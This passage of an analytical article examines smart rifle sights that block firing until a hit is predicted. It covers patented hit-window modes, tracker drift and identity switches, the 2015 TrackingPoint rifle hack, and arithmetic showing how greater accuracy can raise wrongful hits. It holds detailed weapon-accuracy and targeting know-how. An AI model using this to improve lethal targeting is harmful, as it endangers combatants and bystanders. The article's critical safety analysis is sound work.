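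Ehrlich makes the window large in good conditions, with a steady shooter, little wind and a close target, and small in poor ones. The smaller window protects accuracy, but a trembling soldier then has to bring a less steady barrel into it. As an alternative, he allows the computer to adjust the tolerance and permit rapid fire when the shooter shakes or the target moves fast, but he doesn't say whether the window then grows or shrinks.

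The patent also lists modes with different windows:

- For sniping, the window is set for precise shots.
- For return fire, the window may change once the system detects that someone is shooting at the soldier, so that the soldier can fire back as soon as possible.
- Another mode demands high accuracy for the first few rounds and accepts less for later ones.
- For suppressing fire, meant to keep an enemy from shooting or moving, the rifle fires at set intervals of some hundreds of milliseconds while the soldier holds the trigger, even if the computer has found no target.

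A shot fired in suppressing mode doesn't show that the computer predicted a hit. Another option deliberately spreads shots around the target, placing them below, right, left and above it. Ehrlich proposes this for cases where the wind estimate, range or calibration is wrong and a tight group would miss entirely. He acknowledges that it also sends more bullets past the target. An investigator who finds such a pattern around a body could mistake it for panic or poor marksmanship, so they would need to know which mode the soldier had selected.

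One of the numbered claims covers a window that responds to *nearby non-targets*, meaning people or things close to the target that the soldier does not want to hit. If the computer detects more than one moving object, it can tighten the window in case the others are civilians or friendly troops. If nothing else moves, it may loosen the window. The weakness is that the computer relies on movement, so it may not tighten the window for a wounded man on the ground or a child frozen with fear, and may even loosen it. Tightening also lengthens the wait, and the worked example suggests that it adds little protection for people standing well to the side of the target.

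The sights on sale may lack some or all of these modes. Whoever approves a sight should therefore get a written list of its modes from the maker, including the rule that sets the hit window in each mode and who can change that rule. Otherwise, soldiers may train with a different window from the one they use in combat.

### The less-lethal mode

A patent granted in February 2026 adds areas where the rifle may not shoot. IPqwery, a patent database, lists it among Smart Shooter's patents, and gunclaims' *Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026) reproduces the abstract and first claim. The computer follows a locked target and calculates its height from its highest and lowest points. It draws a *safety line* at or below a set percentage of that height and marks one or more aiming regions beneath the line. The rifle can fire only if the computer predicts that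 the bullet will strike inside one of those regions.

For a person 1.8 metres tall and a line at half that height (both figures illustrative), no shot should land above 0.9 metres. But shots scatter around this prediction as they do around any other. With 0.10 metres of vertical scatter, a shot aimed 0.10 metres below the line has a 16% chance of landing above it. Aiming 0.30 metres below reduces the chance to about one in 700. The aiming region must therefore end well below the line, and a tester should measure where the bullets land as well as where the sight draws the line.

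The line is harder to place when a person is partly hidden. If the same person stands behind a wall one metre high, the visible part runs from 1.0 to 1.8 metres, and a computer that mistook this for the whole body would draw the line at 1.4 metres, across the chest. The first claim contains no step for estimating the hidden part. A finished product may have one, but a buyer should test it with people who are kneeling, sitting or standing behind cover. Even a correctly placed line makes a rifle only somewhat less dangerous, since a bullet through the thigh can kill.

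FN Herstal, a Belgian arms maker, takes a different approach with a launcher whose projectiles break up on impact. FN Herstal (2023) describes software that detects human heads, warns the shooter and blocks the trigger. According to EDR Magazine's *FN Herstal details its FN Smart ProtectoR-303T*, the block applies while the aim point is on a head, and the company says its software can recognise heads from all sides and behind glasses, caps, scarves or masks. FN's software therefore blocks fire at one area, while the system in Smart Shooter's patent allows fire only at certain areas. The launcher can fire at a head that FN's software fails to detect, but if Smart Shooter's software finds no person, there is no permitted area and the rifle should stay blocked. The patent's design is safer for the person in front of the rifle but carries a greater risk of false blocks.

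### Moving the barrel to the target

Alternatively, a motor can correct the aim, so the soldier does not have to wait for the barrel to drift into place. The best documented attempt is AIMLOCK, which the US Army developed with Rocky Mountain Scientific Laboratory, a Colorado company. In Rice's presentation, the soldier holds a carriage fitted with the grips, stock and sight, while the barrel and the rifle's working parts move separately inside it. A camera tracks the target, a computer measures how far off the barrel is, and actuators push it back into line, but the soldier still pulls the trigger.

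The Army's stated goal was a cut of at least 10%, and ideally 25%, in the spread of shots caused by the aim's wander. In the worked example, cutting the wander by 25% would raise the hit probability without gating from 12% to 19%, with no delay. To match the larger window's hit probability of 43%, the motors would have to cut the wander by almost two thirds.

The prototypes sometimes did better than the goal, if Rice's summary is right. He reports that skilled and unskilled shooters hit stationary and moving targets more often and in less time, and that on several occasions the system was nearly as accurate with a standing shooter as on a bench rest. But he gives no hit rates, and his office ran the programme.

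Later tests, which included firing from moving vehicles and aircraft, went less well. Bullets landed further off target than the vehicle's speed and the bullet's flight time could explain. Rice's team attributed this to digital latency, the time the system takes to process an image and act on it. With an illustrative delay of 20 milliseconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 0.2 metres, which is more than the radius of the target in the example. Motors can reduce the shooter's wobble, but they add errors if the computer aims using an outdated image. A U.S. Army account nevertheless describes the system as "eliminating aiming errors".

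ZeroMark, a New York company, applies the idea to existing rifles by replacing the stock with a motorised one. The War Zone's *Marines Testing Counter-Drone Rifle Aiming System With Automatically Moving Stock* describes a trial by US Marines in 2024 and repeats the company's claim that its system makes hitting a small drone at 200 yards (183 metres) as easy as hitting a circle 60 feet (18 metres) across, which would make a hit nearly certain for almost anyone. But Axios' *ZeroMark shows off counter-drone gun gear* (2024) reports that some shots missed at a demonstration that year and that novices had to learn to use the device.

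Like a display-only sight, ZeroMark's device does not control the trigger, so it cannot cause a false block. It also cannot stop a bad shot, even if the motors cannot move the barrel far enough to reach the target or the tracker has lost it. With an interlock sight, the soldier has to bring the rifle onto the aim point and may notice while doing so that the aim point is on the wrong person. ZeroMark's motors make the last part of that movement without the soldier.

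A weapon can combine the two methods. One Smart Shooter patent in IPqwery's list covers a sight that can control the firing mechanism while a soldier holds the weapon. When the weapon is on a powered support, the sight drives the support's motors to aim it. The motors would shorten the wait for the aim to enter a small hit window, and the interlock would block shots when the motors had not corrected the aim. Testing the weapon only in the hand or only on the support would not show how it behaves in the other mode.

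## Errors that let the wrong shot through

An interlock sight can release a bad shot at a properly chosen target if some of the numbers behind its prediction are wrong or if the tracker has moved to something else. In either case the aim mark enters the hit window and the rifle fires as usual, so the soldier gets no warning from the trigger.

### Wrong numbers

The drone in the earlier example crosses 150 metres away at 15 metres per second, so the rifle has to point 2.8 metres ahead of it. A 10% error in the bullet's flight time shifts the aim by about 28 centimetres, so a bullet meant for the middle of a drone 35 centimetres wide passes 10 centimetres beyond its edge. A 10% error in range has the same effect, because the computer multiplies the drone's angular speed by the flight time to get the lead angle. If the drone hovers, the error hardly matters, since the correction for the bullet's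 drop changes by less than 2 centimetres.

Ranges estimated from apparent size can be much less accurate. If the computer assumes a width of 35 centimetres and the drone measures 50, the estimate is 105 metres instead of 150 and the lead falls short by 0.84 metres. A laser needs no assumption about size, but the beam can miss a small drone and reflect off trees behind it. If the drone is at 150 metres and the trees are at 200, the lead is a third too long. One version in Ehrlich's patent also lifts the interlock for targets at short range, so a range estimate that is far too short could let through a shot that the computer hasn't checked.

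The computer works out where the barrel points from where the camera points. If a knock turns the sight by one milliradian on its mount, the error shifts every shot by 15 centimetres at 150 metres. In the hit-window example, a constant shift of that size roughly halved the best possible hit rate. Ehrlich proposes letting the sight correct itself. The soldier fires at a calibration target, or in combat at anything a known distance away, and the soldier or the software marks where the bullet struck. A correction based on one shot includes that shot's random scatter. With 10 centimetres of scatter, it is typically wrong by about 10 centimetres in each direction. Averaging over four shots reduces that error to about 5 centimetres.

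Wrong ammunition data has a similar effect to a wrong range. Suppose the computer assumes the bullet will average 800 metres per second, but it averages 720. The bullet arrives 0.02 seconds late, and the drone has flown another 0.31 metres by then.

A crosswind moves a bullet sideways by roughly the wind's speed multiplied by the delay that air resistance causes. Using illustrative speeds throughout, a bullet that leaves the muzzle at 900 metres per second and averages 800 over 150 metres is delayed by about 0.02 seconds, so an unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres per second shifts it 10 centimetres. At 300 metres, with an average of 750, the shift is 33 centimetres. A wind gauge on the rifle measures the wind only at the soldier's position.

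The picture is also always slightly out of date. The computer can allow for a delay of known length, but an extra 20 milliseconds leaves the aim 0.30 metres behind the drone. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) reports results from a test that reproduces this problem by supplying 20 frames a second and reusing the tracker's previous position whenever the tracker is late.

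Glare, smoke and darkness reduce the contrast that the tracker needs. Sunlight can overload part of the image, and smoke adds moving edges and may reflect the laser. In poor light a camera needs longer exposures, which blur anything that moves. The rifle's muzzle flash and recoil also disturb the picture, so in some versions Ehrlich's tracker ignores the video for a few milliseconds around each shot. It then has to find the target again before the next shot.

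| Error | What the soldier may see | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A distance that does not fit the scene, if the sight displays one | Measure again with the laser, if there is one, before pressing the trigger |
| Sight out of line with the barrel | Nothing before the shot; afterwards, hits always off to the same side | Fire several check rounds after a knock or after remounting the sight |
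| Ammunition data | The wrong round in the settings menu | Check the setting when changing magazines, or issue only one type of round |
| Wind | Dust, grass or smoke moving near the target | Enter the wind where the sight allows it, and shorten the permitted range in strong wind |
| Processing lag | A box that trails behind the target | Have the software block the shot when a frame arrives late |
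| Glare, smoke or darkness | A washed-out or grainy picture, or a box that jumps or changes size | Let go of the trigger, and lock again only when the target is clear |

### Deliberately altered data

In 2015 two security researchers, Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger, showed that an outsider could cause such errors on purpose. They bought a TrackingPoint rifle, got into its computer and presented the results at the Black Hat USA security conference (eWeek, *Black Hat Researchers Hack Rifle for Fun*, 2015). In a demonstration for Wired, they made the rifle hit a bullseye 2.5 feet (76 centimetres) from the one the shooter intended, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Hack Linux-Powered, Self-Aiming Smart Rifle, Causing It To Change Targets*. They could also disable the aiming computer. Guns & Ammo reports their claim that they could make the rifle malfunction at a chosen time or place.

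They could not make the rifle fire without the shooter, because a mechanical system controlled firing and required a finger on the trigger (The Next Web, 2015).

TrackingPoint's founder, John McHale, responded to the findings by saying that the shooter has to pull the trigger and is responsible for pointing the rifle in a safe direction, and that "the fundamentals of shooting don't change even if the gun is hacked". He also welcomed the findings and planned to work with the researchers on the rifle's security, according to International Business Times' *Hacked TrackingPoint Sniper Rifle Aims Away From Target*. HotHardware reports that the company was working on a patch. The researchers said they had reported the weaknesses repeatedly and received no answer, according to The Next Web. It estimated that customers had about 1,000 of the rifles.

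McHale is right that the trigger limits what an outsider can do. His argument works on a shooting range, where a bank of earth stops a bullet that goes 76 centimetres astray. It is much weaker for a police marksman aiming at a hostage-taker, because a bullet that far off may hit the hostage. The marksman would have aimed correctly and had no obvious reason to hold fire.

The rifle's Wi-Fi was off by default, and leaving it off was the simplest protection. With a newer sight, a unit can switch off radio links it doesn't need, install only updates that the sight can verify came from the maker, and fire check rounds when the sight returns from repair or loan. The 2015 research covered one product and does not show that SMASH has the same weaknesses. But if a SMASH sight receives targeting data from a soldier's map application, someone independent of the maker should test that link.

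### Drift

The tracker can also fail when every ballistic number is right. *A Theory-grounded Hybrid Neural Network Integrating Complementary Estimation Mechanisms* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in SiamFC, a simple older tracker. SiamFC keeps a picture of the target from the first frame. In each new frame, it searches the area around the last known position and chooses the spot that best matches the picture. The next search starts from that spot, so small errors add up until the target is no longer in the search area. Trackers that update their stored picture can also fail, because once part of a wall gets into the picture, the wall becomes a better match in the next frame.

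Zhou and colleagues counted a failure when the tracker's box overlapped the true one by less than 10% for 30 frames in a row. They separated sudden jumps, often to a distant lookalike, from gradual drift, and averaged the split over several cut-offs between the two. Over eight sets of test videos, the SiamFC tracker failed 509 times, with about 414 gradual failures and 95 jumps. Their own tracker adds a component that makes the estimated position move smoothly. It had only 61 jumps, but gradual failures rose slightly, to 428. A cruder version that took its position only from the smoothing component had fewer than five jumps but 718 failures in all.

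A smooth track can be misleading. A tracking box that slides slowly from a man to the doorpost beside him is harder to notice than one that leaps across the display, especially as the soldier is busy steering the rifle towards the aim mark and will tend to follow it. As the box slides, it visibly contains more and more background. A time limit on the lock can help by making the soldier confirm the target again after a few seconds of waiting. The software can also block the shot when the view in the box becomes a poor match for its stored picture of the target, but a tracker that has absorbed the doorpost into that picture may still report a good match.

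### Loss behind cover

When a target disappears behind a wall, some trackers start to follow something else. Several recent papers document this, including *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026), which describes a tracker that switches to the wrong object while the target is out of sight and may recover once the target reappears. That may be good enough for video analysis, but a rifle may already have fired by then.

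Memory makes the problem worse in some designs. SAM2, a widely used model that outlines objects in video, stores its most recent frames even when the target is absent. Videnović and colleagues note that a very short disappearance can fill this memory with frames that don't contain the target. When they stopped the model from storing such frames, the share of frames in which it successfully tracked the target rose from 88.7% to 90.3%.

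Other trackers extrapolate the target's path, as one version of Ehrlich's does. If a man walking at 1.5 metres per second stops behind a wall, after two seconds the predicted position is three metres from him, and someone else may come out there. Sun, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency*, use a similar rule to follow pedestrians. A new track inherits an old track's identity if it begins within 0.7 seconds and 60 pixels of where the old one ended. That is a sensible guess for traffic monitoring, but in a rifle sight it could pass the lock from a gunman to a neighbour leaving by the same door.

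When a target moves behind a wall, the box marking it may stay on the wall, vanish or reappear on a person who has just come into view. The safest rule is to cancel the lock whenever the target disappears and make the soldier lock again. This delays fire against an enemy who keeps ducking behind cover, and so creates false blocks.

### When two people cross

When two people walk past each other, they briefly overlap in the image. After they separate, the tracker has two candidates of similar size near the expected position and may follow the wrong one, which researchers call an *identity switch*. This is the most dangerous tracker error for a rifle sight because the box still fits a person and the hit prediction for that person may be accurate, so the sight may allow a shot at the wrong person.

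A common tracking score almost hides the error. MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) counts missed people, false detections and identity switches:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + switches) ÷ true positions

IDF1 measures whether each track stays with the same person. It counts the positions that carry the right identity, those that carry a wrong one and those that lack the right one:

IDF1 = 2 × right ÷ (2 × right + wrong + lacking)

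Suppose a tracker follows two people for 100 frames each and swaps their labels halfway through. With two switches in 200 true positions, its MOTA is 99%, which a maker could truthfully advertise. But each track has the right person only half the time, so its IDF1 is 50%.

Sun and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in thermal video from city intersections. On six test clips averaging about eight pedestrians per frame, their basic tracker scored 98.44% on MOTA and 82.25% on IDF1. Six other trackers scored between 57% and 78% on IDF1, although the comparison was not strictly controlled. Thermal cameras record little of the colour and texture that distinguish people in ordinary video, and Sun and colleagues call the silhouettes "nearly interchangeable". Linking broken tracks more carefully raised IDF1 to 84.93%, but that step used the complete clip, whereas a rifle sight has only the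 frames recorded before the shot.

The way researchers score trackers may also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) observes that algorithms gain more from correctly estimating hidden people than they lose through an occasional identity switch. A sight should put avoiding switches first, because losing a target delays the soldier, while a switch may kill the wrong person. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, describes HOTA, a score that balances detection against identity. HOTA is more informative than MOTA, but a buyer should still ask for the number of switches.

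Videnović and colleagues tested trackers that follow a single target, which is closer to what a sight does. They collected 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames contain something that looks like the target. A tracker from 2021 correctly tracked the target in 67.8% of frames, and their own tracker, DAM4SAM, did so in 94.4%. The remaining 5.6% is 84 frames in an average video of 1,500 frames, or nearly three seconds at 30 frames per second.

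DAM4SAM builds on SAM2, which produces three outlines of the target in each frame and uses the one it scores highest. Videnović and colleagues found that shortly before a failure, the rejected outlines already include the lookalike. DAM4SAM uses this disagreement as a warning and stores the frame to help it tell the two objects apart. A rifle sight could use the same warning to withhold the shot, although the researchers did not test that. Ehrlich's patent has a related option, in which the sight tracks everything that moves in the scene to predict a crossing. Without such a feature, the soldier's best protection is to release the trigger when someone passes close to the target, and to check the box before pressing again.

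None of these percentages is the false-release rate of a sight on sale. Most of the test videos last far longer than a single shot, so the trackers have more time to fail, and no soldier watches the box and corrects them. But the videos lack a rifle's recoil, and DAM4SAM's real-time results come from a server with a powerful graphics processor. A battery-powered sight probably has to use a smaller tracker. The same idea also improves smaller trackers, by up to 11% for one and 4% for another. The research is most useful for identifying scenes in which a tracker is likely to fail, such as two similar people crossing.

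### Small drones in thermal images

Drones are hard to track because they occupy so little of the picture. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CST Anti-UAV*, filmed 220 thermal videos of drones, many of them over cities with cars, pedestrians and birds in the background. They trained and tested 20 existing methods. Their main measure, *state accuracy*, averages the overlap between the predicted and true boxes around the drone, and also counts it as a success when the tracker recognises that the drone has left the picture. The best tracker scored 35.92%, compared with a best score of 67.69% on an older and easier set of videos.

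The results for separate conditions are more useful. The winning tracker scored 44.5% when something partly or wholly hid the drone, 26.6% when the drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, and 17.3% when the background was changing around it. It scored 15.8% on "tiny" drones, whose bounding boxes measure at most 10 pixels diagonally. Another tracker scored 28.2% on these but did worse overall. The winner may do worse on tiny drones partly because it searches the whole image, which helps it find a drone that has left and returned but also gives it more background to confuse with a tiny one.

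If a rifle sight's camera has 640 pixels across a 10-degree view (illustrative figures), a quadcopter 35 centimetres wide at 150 metres is less than nine pixels across, close to the limit of the tiny category.

State accuracy reflects how closely the tracker's box overlaps the drone, so a score of 36% doesn't mean that 64% of shots would miss. If a box eight pixels square is two pixels off to one side, the overlap is only 60%, yet at 150 metres the aim would be wrong by just 8 centimetres. Losing the drone altogether is more serious. If the lock moves from a low-flying drone to a car or a pedestrian behind it, the rifle may fire at the street. Rules of use can reduce this risk by forbidding shots at drones with people or traffic behind them, even when the box looks steady.

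The winning tracker scored 31.0% on the new videos after training on the older set and 35.9% after training on footage similar to the new videos. A sight trained mainly on drones against clear sky may therefore perform worse over a town. Newer trackers have brought modest gains. *UAUTrack* (2025) reports a 3.0% lead in state accuracy over the next best single-sensor tracker, but on another thermal drone collection that Xie and colleagues consider relatively clean and simple.

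### What a correct prediction leaves out

Even when the numbers are right and the lock is on the right object, the sight predicts the movement of only the bullet and the target, so it can allow a shot that hits someone who walks into the line of fire. In the hit-window example, the soldier waited an average of 3.2 seconds for a shot through the smaller window. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time and can enter the line of fire from outside the sight's field of view. The bullet can't be stopped once fired, but it takes only 0.19 seconds to travel 150 metres, and the same person moves about 26 centimetres in that time.

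A bystander in the line of fire often doesn't hide a moving target or interrupt the tracking, because the rifle points ahead of the target. If a man runs across at 4 metres per second, 150 metres away, the soldier has to aim 0.75 metres in front of him. Someone standing nearer to the soldier on that line leaves the runner in full view, so the sight stays locked on the runner. Unless the sight checks for such obstacles, as one TrackingPoint patent proposes, the soldier has to watch the area around the aim mark as well as the box.

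The computer also calculates the bullet's path only as far as the target, though the bullet may continue beyond it. A rifle bullet can pass through a person and wound someone behind, and the thin plastic of a small drone will hardly slow it. A tighter hit window helps against near misses but does not protect a person directly behind the target. The display gives no warning of this danger, so soldiers still rely, as with an ordinary sight, on knowing what lies behind the target, including behind thin walls. Moving a few steps to one side, or waiting until the target stands in front of solid ground, may make the shot acceptable.

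Bullets fired at drones also come down. An interlock reduces their number, but the remaining bullets are still dangerous, and that includes many of those that hit. A bullet fired almost straight up stops, falls and speeds up until air resistance balances its weight:

falling speed = √(2mg ÷ ρCA)

Here m is the bullet's mass, g is gravity, ρ is the density of the air, C is the drag coefficient and A is the area facing the airflow. For a 4-gram bullet 5.7 millimetres across, falling end first with a drag coefficient of 0.3 (illustrative figures), the result is about 90 metres per second, which is fast enough to kill a person struck on the head. A tumbling bullet falls more slowly. Most drones are not directly overhead, though, and a bullet fired at a lower angle keeps more of its forward speed and can land kilometres away, well beyond what the soldier can see through the sight. The drone also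 falls, along with any explosive it carries.

The sight could limit where the rifle may fire. Ehrlich describes a training mode that uses a compass to allow shots only in a set direction, and an option that blocks fire into restricted areas on a digital map. Both would also need to limit the barrel's elevation to protect much against falling bullets. Without such a function, the commander has to set the permitted directions and angles before the shooting starts, and mark them with landmarks that soldiers can recognise while looking up at a drone.

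## Locking onto the wrong person

An interlock sight makes all its checks after the soldier has chosen a target. If the soldier mistakes a length of pipe for a rifle and locks onto the man carrying it, the sight will help the soldier hit him, and an engineer who tests the sight afterwards will find no fault.

### What a human shape does not show

Finding a person in a picture is far easier than deciding whether a soldier may shoot that person. Fighters, civilians and comrades all have the same outline, and a comrade may carry the same rifle as the soldier aiming at him. A man with his hands up may have been a lawful target seconds earlier, and a wounded man may still have his weapon beside him. To tell these people apart, a soldier needs to know how they are dressed, what they are doing and what the unit saw before the soldier took aim. A magnifying sight can help the soldier see clothing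 and hands, but it shows only a narrow part of the scene.

*Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research (Bryant, 2009), describes judging whether a person is hostile as a gradual build-up of evidence. Signs that the person is hostile raise the soldier's readiness to act, contrary signs lower it, and the soldier acts when readiness crosses a threshold. In Bryant's hypothetical example, the soldier sees a person, then a uniform, then an AK-47 rifle, and then recognises an Afghan policeman, which overturns the earlier evidence. A soldier who locks on when he sees the AK-47 will get that last piece of evidence, if at all, while busy steering the aim mark.

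Expectations also affect the judgement. In one experiment Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some blocks of 12 encounters, their instructions warned of a general threat. After a warning, they reported more hostile soldiers but did not become significantly better at spotting real enemies. They also mistook more friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies, but the increase was marginal, so this is only weak evidence that an alarming briefing can make soldiers more likely to lock onto the wrong person.

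Target-recognition software would not yet solve the problem. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a US Army Research Laboratory briefing, Tweedell (2022) calls current artificial intelligence for small arms "brittle". Target recognition can fail in situations outside its training or when an enemy changes appearance or tactics. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes how eight US Marines turned somersaults, hid beneath a cardboard box or posed as a tree, and all got past a system trained to recognise Marines.

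The Marines defeated only software that detects people. Telling fighters from civilians is harder, because fighters would have strong reasons to look like civilians, and civilians would not know what might cause the software to misclassify them.

### Why a more accurate rifle can hit more of the wrong people

A wrongful hit can happen in two ways. The soldier may aim at the wrong person and hit, or he may miss and the bullet may strike a bystander. Let m be the share of shots aimed at the wrong person, p the hit probability and s the chance that a miss strikes a bystander. Then:

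wrongful hits per shot = m × p + s × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives:

wrongful hits per shot = s + (m − s) × p

An interlock raises p, the chance that a shot hits the person it is aimed at. This reduces wrongful hits only if m, the chance that the target is the wrong person, is smaller than s, the chance that a miss hits a bystander. If m is larger, every gain in accuracy adds wrongful hits, because the extra hits on wrongly chosen people outnumber the stray hits that the sight prevents.

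Suppose soldiers fire 1,000 single shots, with m at 2% and s at 0.5% (both illustrative), and the sight raises the hit probability from 20% to 80%.

| Hit probability | Wrong people hit | Bystanders hit by misses | All wrongful hits | Intended targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 8 | 196 |
| 80% | 16 | 1 | 17 | 784 |

As its makers promise, the sight reduces the number of bystanders hit, from 4 to 1. But soldiers still choose the wrong person in 20 of the 1,000 shots, and the sight raises the number of those people hit from 4 to 16. The total number of people hit by mistake therefore rises from 8 to 17.

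Other values of m and s can reverse the result. These are also illustrative:

| Situation | m | s | Wrongful hits at p = 20% | Wrongful hits at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear front line, few civilians | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Known gunman in a crowd | 2% | 5% | 44 | 26 |
| Unknown gunman in a crowd | 10% | 5% | 60 | 90 |

A crowd raises s, which favours the interlock, but it also makes the gunman harder to pick out, so m may rise faster than s. Whether the sight makes a street safer or more dangerous can therefore depend on how well the soldiers know whom they are looking for.

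The formula leaves out bullets that go through the target and hit someone behind. If this happens in a share q of hits, the condition becomes m + q < s, which is harder for the interlock to meet.

### When the calculation changes

The example counts single shots, but a soldier with an ordinary sight who misses will often fire again. If he keeps firing until he hits, he hits the wrongly chosen person anyway, and the misses along the way endanger everyone nearby. With the figures from the first table, a soldier who fires up to n rounds and stops at the first hit causes this many wrongful hits in 1,000 engagements:

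wrongful hits = 40 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

That is 8 for one round, 14 for two, 20 for three and 27 for five. The soldier with the interlock causes 17 with one round, and about 21 if he also fires until he hits. The interlock therefore does more harm than an ordinary sight when soldiers fire one or two rounds, and less when they would otherwise fire four or more. The difference depends on whether a first miss gives the wrongly chosen person a chance to take cover or shout, or the soldier a chance to realise his mistake.

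The result also depends on whether a commander counts wrongful hits per shot or per intended target hit. For every 100 intended targets hit, the example gives 4.1 wrongful hits at the lower hit probability and 2.2 at the higher one. This ratio always falls as accuracy rises, whatever m and s are. It is the better measure for a battle that ends once a certain number of enemy fighters are out of action. The count per shot is more relevant at a checkpoint, where soldiers fire when somebody alarms them, because accurate shooting does not reduce the number of people who alarm them.

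The wait for the shot might also lower m by giving the soldier a second look. To bring the total in the example back from 17 to 8, soldiers would have to notice 56% of their wrong choices and release the trigger, which would reduce m from 2% to just under 0.9%. In the hit-window example, the mean wait was 3.2 seconds with the smaller window and 0.9 seconds with the larger one. Three seconds may be enough to see that a supposed weapon is a pipe, though the soldier has to steer the rifle meanwhile.

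On the other hand, the sight may raise m, because a soldier who expects to hit at 300 metres may take shots he would once have thought pointless, and faces and hands are harder to make out at that distance. Anyone comparing accidents before and after a unit receives the sight should therefore record the range of each shot.

### Helping soldiers to identify people

Armies have tried to reduce friendly fire with devices that identify friendly troops. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, whose experiments Bryant summarises, studied a combat identification aid in which a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means that the person is a friend, but someone who sends no reply could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder does not work.

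Suppose, for illustration, that a soldier can see 60 friends, 30 civilians and 10 enemy fighters, and that 5% of the transponders fail. The aid gets no reply from 3 friends, all 30 civilians and all 10 fighters. Even though the aid works for 95% of friends, a soldier who assumes that anyone who doesn't reply is hostile would be wrong about 33 of those 43 people.

The researchers measured how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. From these rates they calculated how well each person told the two apart and how ready that person was to shoot. They then compared this readiness with the best level, given how often enemies appeared and what each outcome was worth. The difference showed whether the person relied on the aid too much or too little.

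In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was. They trusted an aid they believed was accurate and relied on one they trusted, but their trust did not closely follow its true accuracy. When they were told its true reliability, they relied on it appropriately. The second experiment changed how the aid was switched on and how it gave its answer. Both changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so questionnaires that ask soldiers how far they trust a device may not show how much they will rely on it.

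A third experiment showed participants the aid's reliability on the display. They told friend from foe better when a symbol faded as the reliability fell, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identity instead of separating them. This suggests that any identification symbol in a rifle sight should itself show how uncertain the identification is, because a soldier has no time to look up a percentage in a corner of the display.

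The US Army has since considered artificial intelligence for the sight itself. *Intelligent squad weapon* (Geuss and colleagues, 2019) raises the design questions of how a weapon sight should present such information and how the soldier could correct the software, but it reports no experiment. Tweedell's later briefing proposes one very close to the question here. Soldiers would aim at highlighted targets using a weapon with a modified trigger, and researchers would vary the size of the area in which a shot is allowed.

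Tweedell also proposes collecting training images during soldiers' normal tasks, using their movements with the weapon to help label the images. This would save a lot of labour, but it carries a risk he does not mention. If the software treats whatever soldiers aim at as a threat, it will also be trained on their mistakes.

### What boxes on the display do

A box around a person can influence a soldier even if it carries no information about who that person is. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of highlighting on 40 active-duty US soldiers. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded an entry point. A soldier approached among civilians, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot him or let him pass. The soldier's camouflage ranged from clearly friendly to clearly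 hostile, with blends in between. In one block of trials he was surrounded by a yellow box, in another he had a soft glow, and in a third he had no marking. The boxes and glows also appeared on three or four civilians at a time, to imitate the errors of real software.

The highlighting did not change the overall rate of friend-or-foe errors. Participants decided when the soldier was 25 metres away if a box marked him, 27.3 metres if a glow did and 27.7 metres if he was unmarked, so the box slightly delayed the decision. The highlighting also did not help them notice the soldier sooner, but he could appear in only four places, so he was easy to find without it.

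Gardony and colleagues also looked for *attentional tunnelling*, in which a conspicuous marking draws so much attention that people miss other things. Earlier studies they review found this effect with military displays, and found that software markings on medical images can lead doctors to stop searching too early. Their own participants, who also had to report any civilian in a nearby window, reported 87.5% of them, and the boxes made no notable difference. But a civilian appeared in about 80% of the trials, always in one of four windows, so participants knew where to look. The effect in medicine is worst when the thing to find is rare, as an unexpected child in a doorway would be. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that boxes in a rifle sight are harmless.

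The errors themselves are more worrying than the boxes. Participants judged 31% of friendly soldiers to be enemies and 15% of enemies to be friends. Since there were equal numbers of each, the share of wrong targets among those they chose to shoot follows:

m = 31 ÷ (31 + 85) ≈ 27%

This is far too high for a field estimate, because a third of the patterns were almost even blends on which participants did no better than chance. With unmixed patterns the error rate fell to 6.6%, and more of those errors involved letting an enemy through than hitting a friend. The useful finding is that participants tended to see an enemy when the pattern was unclear. *What I don't know can hurt you*, a study of how people judge attacks that endanger bystanders, found a similar tendency to assume that unidentified people in a war zone are combatants.

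Soldiers also find it hard to hold back. In *Examining cognition in action*, active-duty US infantry soldiers did a shoot-or-don't-shoot drill in an augmented-reality simulator and shot when they should have held fire roughly 20–30% of the time. Those who did worse on a laboratory test of sustained attention tended to make more of these errors. With an interlock sight, a soldier who changes his mind has to release a trigger he is already pressing, which may well require the same kind of self-control, though the drill did not test that.

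The value of m depends on who is in front of the rifle as well as on how often soldiers misidentify people, so it is not the same as an error rate in a drill. Suppose, for illustration, that a patrol meets 100 people, of whom 10 are fighters, and its soldiers recognise nine of the fighters but mistake 5% of the others for fighters. On average, they will decide to shoot nine fighters and 4.5 of the 90 others, so a third of the people they choose are the wrong ones. This share grows as the number of fighters falls, even if the soldiers' error rates stay the same.

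### Advice from a machine

Giving soldiers an opinion about who a target is can make their choices worse. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them in half the trials, at random.

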